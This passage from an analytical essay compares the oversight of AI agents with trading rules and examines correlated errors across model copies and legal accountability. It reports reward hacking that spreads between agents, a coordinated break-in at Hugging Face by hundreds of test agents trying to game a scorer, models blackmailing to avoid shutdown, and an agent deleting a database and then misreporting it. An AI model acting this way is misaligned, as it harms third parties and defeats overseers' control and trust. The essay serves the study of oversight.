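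An alert alone would not have saved Knight. At its rate of trading, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, and someone would then have had to react to the alert. The order limits matter more because they work without anyone having to react.

A firm cannot avoid the EU rules by having a person approve the trades. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued guidance to national supervisors on algorithmic trading, which also touches on AI. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* notes that trading counts as algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm sets even one feature of the order, such as its price.

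### Licensed people, limited machines

The American and European rules differ in detail but divide the work similarly. People in key roles must show that they are competent, through formal registration in the United States and staff training in the EU. Automated controls limit what the trading algorithms can do. The firm is responsible for both its staff and its algorithms, and the rules don't rely on exams or fines for the algorithms themselves.

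This is the *same function* reading of comparable oversight. Human traders and algorithms both have position limits and supervisors, though software enforces the algorithm's limit and its supervisor has a kill switch. A human trader also has a reason to worry about losing the job, which an algorithm lacks. To make up for that, regulators ask for tests and automatic limits that they would not ask of one slow human trader.

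How well this works is hard to measure, because orders that a limit blocks don't make the news. The failures do show that the rules depend on how firms apply them. Knight lost its $460 million more than a year after the Market Access Rule took effect. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* recounts that after Nordic share prices suddenly crashed in 2022, ESMA reviewed how firms across the EU were applying their limits on orders. That review led to the February 2026 guidance, which concentrates on areas where national supervisors had been applying the rules differently.

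Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that existing safeguards suit AI agents, because trading pauses and emergency central bank loans take effect over minutes, hours or days, while agents can act in milliseconds. The objection is fair for those measures, but it doesn't apply to a limit checked before each order leaves the firm, because no order is sent until it passes the check.

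In *The red flag for AI?*, the cybersecurity specialist Palmer applies a similar lesson to AI in general. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Palmer thinks that having a person approve every AI decision would hold AI back in the same way, and that testing, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs control repeated errors better. He would keep human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

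Palmer argues by analogy and gives no error rates, but Knight's case partly supports him. Senior staff saw the positions growing and still could not act as quickly as a simple limit would have, however closely they watched their screens. However, an automatic cut-off has to measure something, such as the size of a broker's order. It is less obvious what a company should measure when an agent drafts contracts or edits a database.

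### When a harmful action looks like a normal one

The agent that pays suppliers is the closest to a trading algorithm of those described so far. Each payment has an amount and a recipient, so the company can cap the total paid per hour. It can also compare outgoing payments with approved invoices, which is the kind of check Knight lacked. But if a forged invoice for an ordinary amount gets approved, the payment will pass both checks.

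Other kinds of work provide even less information on which to base a limit. The command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder contains rubbish or the company's customer records. Bad legal advice can look like good advice until a court rejects it a year later. The delay in the formula is then a year, and checking the agent every two minutes will not shorten it unless the checker can recognise bad advice.

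Trading has harms like this as well. Suppose a trader places a large order to make others think demand is strong, intending to cancel it before anyone accepts. The order may look just like an honest one, because the difference lies in the trader's intention and perhaps in a pattern across many orders. The EU rules rely on surveillance systems to stop this, not on a price or size limit. These systems must raise an alert by the following day at the latest, whereas alerts for signs of disorderly trading must come within five seconds. The rules also call for firms to keep both false alarms and missed cases to a minimum.

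Even in trading, the field with the most experience of fast machines, automatic limits deal mainly with harms that can be detected from numbers. For manipulation, regulators depend much more on records, investigation and punishment. These slow methods are workable partly because many manipulative trades each do limited damage and because a fined firm can pay. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI agents. For example, if an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong person, no later penalty can undo the disclosure.

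A company can still limit an agent's exposure without defining harm. The EU requires limits on how many markets an algorithm trades in and how many orders it sends, and nobody has to judge whether an order is good to apply them. A company could similarly cap how many records an agent may change, or how many outsiders it may e-mail, before someone reviews its work. But such caps also block good actions. A cap low enough to contain an agent's mistakes may also stop it when it is working correctly during a busy hour. A broker can set its limits using years of trading data, but a company that started using an agent last month has little data to use.

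Limits also have to be placed where the agent cannot avoid them. In the stock market, orders reach an exchange through a broker, and the law can require checks at that point. Agents act through websites, e-mail and other companies' software, so no single checkpoint could protect everyone they might harm. The deployer can program the scaffolding that carries out an agent's commands to refuse some of them, so checks could go there. But some AI models search for ways around limits, which Power Peg never did. Better Markets notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models breaking out of isolated test environments to reach their goals.

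*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a working technical limit can control what an agent is able to reach without settling what it has the authority to do. The payments agent might have access to every supplier's account even though its instructions cover only this month's invoices. The paper proposes registering each agent under a legally responsible person or company and having software compare each act with the applicable contracts and laws as it happens. This would extend the idea of a pre-trade limit to legal authority, but someone would have to write those contracts and laws in a form that software can apply, which is much harder than writing down a maximum order size. The paper lists testing in practice among the open questions.

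Stopping an agent is harder than cancelling orders, too. Kill functionality withdraws only orders that nobody has accepted yet. It would have stopped Knight's losses from growing, but Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought. Withdrawing an agent's access likewise prevents its next action but does not recall a sent e-mail or restore a deleted file. If the agent is halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system, stopping it immediately might leave both systems unusable. The company needs to decide in advance who may stop the agent and what that person should do afterwards. Knight had not made these decisions for its router.

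FINRA's approach to licensing only partly suits AI agents. It assumes that someone at the firm can understand the algorithm well enough to judge how it will behave, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. The requirement for algorithms that a firm buys from others is a more useful precedent. The firm must put a qualified person in charge of monitoring them, and a company with a payments agent could do the same. FINRA has since set out separate expectations for brokers that use AI agents.

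The firm's responsibility is the easiest part to carry over to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on how the system works or on defining harmful actions in advance. Better Markets wants the law to state plainly that a company that deploys an agent is responsible for everything the agent does. US banking regulators have been slower to act. When they updated their guidance on how banks should manage model risk in April 2026, for the first time in 15 years, they left out agentic AI because it was too new and changing quickly. They promised to ask for information on it later, and in the meantime banks have to set their own limits for agents.

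## Scale and the repetition of one mistake across many copies

The other half of premise 3 is scale, meaning the number of copies of an agent at work at once. A company that hires 1,000 clerks gets people who learned the job in different places and tend to make different mistakes. If it runs 1,000 copies of one model instead, the copies share the same training and so the same faults, even if they work no faster than people. Mistakes that many copies make together because of a shared cause are called correlated errors.

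### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose workers process batches of 1,000 invoices and have a 1% chance of making a mistake on each one. If the mistakes are independent, so that a mistake on one invoice doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, batches will contain 10 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). Fewer than one batch in a million would contain 30 or more.

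Now suppose that any errors come from one shared fault. For example, there might be a 1% chance that all the copies read the bank account number from the wrong line. The expected number of errors in the batch is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical paper on teams of agents, uses a simple model in which all the copies share one outcome with some probability and otherwise err independently. The table applies this model to the invoices, with a 10% chance of a shared outcome in the middle column.

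| | Always independent | 10% chance of a shared outcome | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per batch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.004% | 10% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

A company that ran one batch a day would, in the middle column, get a whole batch wrong about once every three years.

Scale supports premise 3 where many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out. If each error costs $1,000, a company loses an average of $10,000 a batch in all three columns. A large company might not care whether it pays that steadily or loses $1 million once in a hundred batches. A company with $500,000 in the bank could survive the steady losses but not the sudden one.

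Correlated error also makes a good record less informative. If workers made errors independently at a rate of 1%, they would process a batch of 1,000 invoices perfectly about once in 23,000 tries, so a perfect batch is strong evidence that their error rate is lower. If copies of an agent always succeed or fail together, the same error rate produces 99 perfect batches in 100, so a thousand correct invoices are only as informative as one.

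### How far models share their mistakes

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to questions about popular misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

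*effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

N is the number of copies and ρ (rho) is the correlation. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A million copies would be equivalent to about the same number, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. In the experiments, 40 copies were no more accurate than one. The questions about misconceptions may have raised the correlation, since models learn the same myths from the same internet. Companies also use much larger models for agents than the experiments did.

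Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. When Begin and colleagues compared different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models also behaved more alike in simulated trading.

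Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, consulting all three is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, so ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.6 independent forecasters. Spiro tested older models, but Kim and colleagues' finding gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

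If 20 employers use one model to rank the same applicants and each interviews the top quarter, the other three-quarters get no interview anywhere. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with a randomly chosen model for each employer, about a fifth of applicants still got no interview. If the employers had picked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of that fifth may be unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other places to apply.

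Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that any measure of excess agreement depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions a researcher includes. Most people get hard questions wrong, for instance, whether or not they have anything else in common. It is therefore risky to apply a figure such as 0.77 to invoices or contracts.

Comparing people and models on the same material avoids part of this problem. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot fake legal evidence in 999 images. The models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 with people's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller gap, with 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. A person is therefore likely to be a more independent check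 on an AI model than a second AI model, though the person may still be bad at spotting errors.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies can also pick up bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could submit honest work and fail, report the problem, or cheat and pass.

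Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even without a planted cheat, a third of agents in new teams with an empty record cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

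In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it, because the record had shown them how to pass the faulty test. A company might see a similar result if it sent all its staff the details of a rejected false expense claim. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

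The large number of agents makes these findings look more general than they are. About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents used a single OpenAI model, so the findings are mostly evidence about that model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, so the temptation to cheat was unusually strong. The cheating also didn't always persist. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

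### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many agents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden code. The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible.

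Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July one posted a request for help. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reconstructs what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from METR and the safety group Redwood Research. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

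One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test so that the rest could learn from the results. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face on the public internet and shared them. The next morning it found a flaw in the company's systems. Another agent confirmed the flaw and posted it, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join the attack. METR puts the total at about 700, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

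Hundreds of AI agents launched an attack to find out how their test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Most already had the hidden code, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents spent days on it because they shared the same false belief.

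Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One agent stopped because of these doubts, then resumed after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Redwood Research suggests that training may be partly responsible. Developers teach agents to take assignments from other agents so that the agents can share large jobs, and this may have grown into a general habit of doing what other agents ask.

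A fraud that needed 700 office workers would probably fail because someone would tell a manager. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report the group, although OpenAI describes a few that acted to stop the transfer of private data.

It is less clear how much the agents gained from their numbers. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, even over a long run, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Anderson also cites tests by Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many security flaws as separate agents with the same computing budget. METR's evidence is also limited, because its researchers had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading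 to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages, and on 27 June the on-call team investigated an alert and decided that the test could continue. In early July the company rebuilt the agents' messaging software, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents then set up a new message board. The alert that exposed them came on 19 July, 11 days after the request for help and six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

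OpenAI has since locked away the model that led the attack and paused some of its training of new models. It now requires AI monitors to check the written reasoning of its more capable agents during tests and training that involve tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight Capital had no such rule for its router. Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents, which exchanged nearly 300 messages in an average half-hour in July. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

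The problem is not confined to OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### What identical copies make easier

A developer can test, correct or withdraw copies of a model more easily than any profession can do the same with its members. A medical board has to examine every surgeon, because one surgeon's results are weak evidence of another's skill. A developer can test one model at length and apply the results to every copy that runs with the same instructions and tools. The 84 honest reports from Claude Opus 5.5 are an example of copies behaving alike to everyone's benefit.

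Investigations can also go much further with AI agents than with people. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' past work, including their written reasoning. It then built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Inspectors looking into a surgeon's mistake can't repeat the operation under different conditions, and the surgeon wouldn't agree to let them read her thoughts.

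Once the developer understands a fault, it can correct every copy in one update. Surgeons have to hear about a better technique, accept it and change their habits, which can take years. A shared fault also produces the same kind of mistake everywhere, so an auditor who finds one misread invoice can search for the rest, whereas the mistakes of ten clerks with unrelated bad habits have to be tracked down separately.

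If correction fails, the developer can withdraw all copies of a faulty model together, as OpenAI did, since they all have the fault. A medical board could hardly suspend every surgeon who trained at the same hospital because one made a serious mistake. That would be unfair to the others, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

People's errors weren't fully independent even before AI. Surgeons who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its errors. Spiro found that the models' errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. The comparison covered only five subjects, so it is weak evidence.

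These advantages are real, but each has a limit. A test of one copy applies to the others only if it resembles their working conditions. A developer that tested Vaid's main model alone would have seen 7% of agents cheat and might have been unprepared for 94% to do so. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that groups can develop biases that are absent in single models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of up to 500 agents and found that larger groups were at least as susceptible to such problems. Anderson points out that developers rarely publish tests of groups.

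An update can also spread a fault to every copy, much as Knight Capital's attempted repair spread one to all its servers. Before the developer can withdraw the model, someone has to notice the fault, and users then have to manage without the model. If 10,000 companies pay their suppliers through one model, withdrawing it stops payments at all of them, so the developer may hesitate. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies that other people run.

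### More checks or different ones

More of the same checks would do little about correlated errors. Suppose a company reviews 100 of its 1,000 invoices at random. If the errors are independent, reviewing 200 would catch about twice as many. But if a shared fault affects every invoice, the first competent review finds it and the other 99 add nothing. If the fault affects only the five invoices in an unusual format, 100 random reviews will miss it about six times in ten, while testing one invoice in each format would find it. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model may also have the fault and approve every affected invoice.

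Changing when the checks happen and who does them would help more. The company could review the first 10 invoices that a new version of the agent handles before letting it handle the other 990. It could give the reviews to a person or a different model, after measuring how often the reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting the companies that supply the models is a poor substitute for measuring shared mistakes. A cap on payments should apply to all the copies together, just as a broker's limits apply to the whole firm as well as to each customer. Agents that can read one another's work need testing as a group.

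An agent used at many companies needs an additional check, in which someone compares its mistakes across those companies. This has no close equivalent for an accounts clerk, who works at only one. If the agent misreads the same invoice format at 10,000 companies, each may see one odd payment and treat it as a minor slip. Only someone who receives reports from many of them, such as the developer or a regulator, could recognise the shared fault.

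## Whether software can be held to account as a person can

Spending caps and reviews will not catch every bad payment an agent makes, and somebody has to answer for the ones that get through. Being accountable for an act can mean having to explain it, compensate for it or take punishment for it. Suppose again that a clerk pays herself through a fake supplier. Holding her to account does four things: the threat of prison deters other clerks from copying her, dismissal keeps her away from the payment system, investigators can press her to explain how she did it, and a court can order her to pay the money back.

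Some of these four functions work quite well on an AI agent, and others hardly work at all. The maxim that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision is therefore too simple. RedMonk's *IANAL agent edition* (2024) reproduces the maxim, which supposedly comes from a 1970s IBM presentation.

### Deterring and removing an agent

An employer can influence a clerk with a bonus or the threat of dismissal because the clerk wants money and a good reputation. Such incentives are a usual remedy for untrustworthy human agents, but Kolt argues that they lose most of their force with AI. An AI agent has no salary to lose, and the threat of prison or disgrace does not deter it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how agency law applies to AI, likewise concludes that liability cannot discipline a model directly.

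Incentives may also address the wrong problem. People often harm their employers by putting their own interests first, whereas Kolt thinks that AI agents more often fail because they are not good enough at the task. A bonus would not have taught the vending-machine agent to stop selling metal cubes below cost. But lack of skill does not explain every failure, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled.

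A developer can change an agent's conduct more directly through training, which rewards the model for some responses and penalises it for others. Punishing one clerk deters others only if they hear about it and fear the same treatment, but retraining a model changes every copy that gets the update. A court cannot retrain the model itself, and the company that deployed the agent usually can't either. The developer also can't be sure what the model has learned. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare it to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and may learn only to use the bedroom instead.

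Arbel and his co-authors nevertheless think that the law can deter agents. An agent pursues goals, and it already changes its approach when one route is slow or expensive. If breaking the law would make it lose money or computing power that it needs for its goal, a competent agent should obey, whether or not it feels anything. In their online simulation, readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal penalties change.

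A simulation that spells out the penalties provides some evidence, but it leaves out the hope of escaping them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check on their answers and looked for a way to beat it, which is not the reaction a legislator would want.

A fine can hurt an agent only if the agent values its own money, and Kolt also worries that such an agent would have a reason to put its own interests before its user's. Employers already have this problem with employees. An agent that valued its freedom would similarly have a reason to resist being switched off. The threat of punishment would therefore work best on agents that developers should avoid building.

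Removal is much more promising, because a developer can withdraw every copy it still controls, whereas a clerk fired for theft may find another job with an employer who doesn't check references. Of the sanctions Kolt groups under enforcement, ending the relationship carries over best to AI. But a capable agent might resist. In simulations cited by Arbel and colleagues, some models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. The researchers who ran the simulations designed them to create a conflict between the model's goals, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it would.

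It can also be unclear what has to be switched off. Stopping one copy of a model may be enough if each copy pursues only its own user's request, but it achieves little if all the copies share one goal, because the others will keep pursuing it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces), partly because of the risk that a model will act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving the weights will not have the intended effect if the goals belong to individual copies or groups of copies rather than to the model as a whole.

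### Explanations and compensation

People can demand an explanation only for acts they notice, so explanation depends on monitoring. Kolt expects monitoring to be another remedy that works less well for AI agents. Watching many fast agents is expensive, and some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even for someone who sees all of it. Companies can use other AI systems to monitor the agents, but those systems may have the same faults.

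Once someone notices, investigators have better evidence than a clerk would give them. The scaffolding can record every command, and many models write out their reasoning as they work. But Kolt warns that this reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. An agent's report of what it has done can also be false. Arbel and colleagues mention a coding agent that was told to change nothing but in 2025 deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly said the data could not be recovered.

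Clerks also lie, but one who lies to investigators risks further punishment, and one who confesses may get a lighter sentence. Neither prospect gives an agent a reason to be truthful. Investigators should therefore rely on the record of commands to establish what happened, and treat the agent's own account as a lead to check. They may well find it easier to establish what an agent did than what a person did, but they may find it harder to establish why.

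An agent owns nothing, so it cannot compensate anyone, but clerks rarely pay for their mistakes either. A clerk who sends $1 million to the wrong account could not repay it out of her salary, and the law usually makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Victims already depend on the employer's money, and the employer is still there when an agent prepares the payments instead of a clerk.

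The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of US agency law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If a company's software sends a payment, the company has sent that payment. Only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, and this category includes companies but not programs. Maritime law does allow people to sue a ship, but people still have to conduct the ship's defense.

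A Canadian tribunal reasoned in much the same way in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline tried to treat its chatbot as legally separate. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the C$880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

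The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot (Sookman 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*). The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 (Mondaq, *It was my chatbot not me*).

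The decision is a limited guide to what courts will do about agents. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. The facts were also simple, because one company ran the website and it gave a customer one wrong answer about the company's own policy. Carelessness would have been much harder to find if the software had done something that even a careful company would not have expected.

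### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about it and had enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator answers for how he uses it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer answers for the defect. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or prevent. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either one, and that society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

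Matthias requires too much control before holding someone responsible. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, but he is responsible because he could foresee that it might bite one. Likewise, a company that gives an agent access to its payment system can't predict the particular mistake but can expect some mistakes. The company decides whether to use the agent, how much money the agent can move and who reviews its work. Knight Capital's managers could not have predicted that Power Peg would start running again after nine years, but they could have asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

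The law often requires people to pay compensation even when they are not at fault. An employer may owe compensation for a clerk's mistake even if it chose and supervised her well, and legislators could apply the same rule to mistakes by AI agents. This would settle who pays but not who is to blame. The philosopher John Danaher has called the remaining problem a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but find nobody who deserves it. Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that punishment is only one way of holding someone responsible, and that people can still demand answers and insist on changes.

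These replies are convincing where some company could foresee the general kind of harm, but less so where nobody had reason to expect it. Under the Restatement, a company that supervises an agent badly is negligent only if the harm was foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems as unpredictable as today's. He also describes a perverse incentive. If liability depends on how closely a company controls an agent, the company can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. A court that accepted the responsibility gap as an excuse would reward companies for paying less attention.

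When an automated system fails, the wrong person sometimes gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the system's human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and neglected the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a crisis.

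The person who approves an agent's payments could end up in a similar position. At Coupa, for example, one approval covers a whole batch. If one payment turns out to be fraudulent, the record will show that a person approved it, but may not show that she had ten minutes for the whole batch or that the forged invoice looked like the others.

Elish built her argument on a few accidents, so it doesn't show how often people are blamed for the failures of automated systems. People can also shift blame onto software. Air Canada blamed its chatbot, and some managers in Wiles's experiment shifted responsibility to an "AI employee". Some operators do deserve blame. A reviewer who approves payments without opening the file has done her job badly, and she is one of the few participants whom the threat of discipline can still influence. But if she lacked the time, information or authority to stop the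 payment, it would be fairer to blame whoever designed the review.

### Working out which agent acted

Before anyone can be held to account for an act, someone has to establish who or what did it. In a story that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a man agrees to let an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Those agents use an online mapping service that runs its own AI systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, every surviving system reports that it stayed within its instructions, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the connection.

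The story raises two problems, which Arbel and colleagues call thin and thick identity. Thin identity means linking each act to a human or company, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Without it, victims have nobody to sue, and a regulator cannot tell whether an agent comes from a licensed supplier. People who use agents may prefer not to be traced, since that would expose them to liability. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

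Thick identity means dividing the agents themselves into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals, so that the law can punish the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an agent could behave like the twins in either case, and they can split or merge as they work.

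Arbel and colleagues think the law needs thick identity because holding only the owner liable isn't enough. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Suing Walmart may make sense if it hired or supervised him carelessly, but nobody would want a legal system that could punish only Walmart. The employee knew his plans and could have stopped himself, while the company could not watch him every minute. Owners of AI agents are often in the same position as Walmart.

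One proposed answer is the A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate, which would link each act to its owners. The agents in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose agents shared control more widely would waste their resources and go out of business. In time, each surviving company would behave like a single agent that could be fined.

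The certificate is the more persuasive half of this plan. The other half depends on the disputed claim that fines would deter agents, and on badly run A-corps going bankrupt before they do serious harm. In a Jotwell review of Kolt's article, Eliza Mik also doubts the plan's premise. She regards agents as software and asks exactly when a tool becomes an actor. Apparent disloyalty may just result from a careless instruction or bad programming, and punishing the software would fix neither.

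The Hugging Face break-in shows how different the two problems are. All the agents were OpenAI's, so thin identity was not a problem. Deciding which of them deserved punishment would have been much harder, but OpenAI didn't have to decide, because it could lock away the whole model. Even thin identity would be difficult to establish where agents from several companies work together, as in the wifi story.

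### Milei and Harari on companies run by AI

The A-corp would have human owners, but Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed going further in early June 2026, as Daily Maverick recounts. In a *Financial Times* article with his deregulation minister, he announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and operate, with human shareholders allowed but not required. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected in the same newspaper on 8 June.

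Harari's best argument is that a human chief executive fears prison as well as bankruptcy, while an AI chief executive would have only the company to lose and might do anything to save it. In his article, translated on the Nepali news site Ratopati as *AI Legal Personhood*, he cites tests in which models that were losing at chess tampered with the game to win. He expects AI-run companies to be equally quick to exploit gaps in the law. They could also own property, hire workers, sue people and give money to political campaigns. Harari calls this a "master key" to a country's financial, economic and political systems, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He fears an "AI-state", whose inhabitants would live under non-human companies as the people of Batavia, now Jakarta, once lived under the Dutch East India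 Company.

Milei replied in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that legal personhood ties assets to an activity so that victims have something to claim against, and that these assets matter more if AI-run companies are riskier than others. He added that people exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. He said the Dutch East India Company could rule Batavia because the state had granted it an army and the power to make treaties, whereas an ordinary company has neither and can be dissolved by a court.

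Milei also found a tension in Harari's argument, asking why an AI system would do anything to avoid bankruptcy if punishment means nothing to it. If bankruptcy is like death to the system, it has more at stake than a human executive and should be more careful. This is a good reply for a healthy company but not for a failing one. Suppose an AI-run company has $1 million and must pay a debt of $2 million tomorrow. It will fail if it does nothing, so it loses nothing by trying an illegal gamble, whereas a human executive in the same position still has prison to fear.

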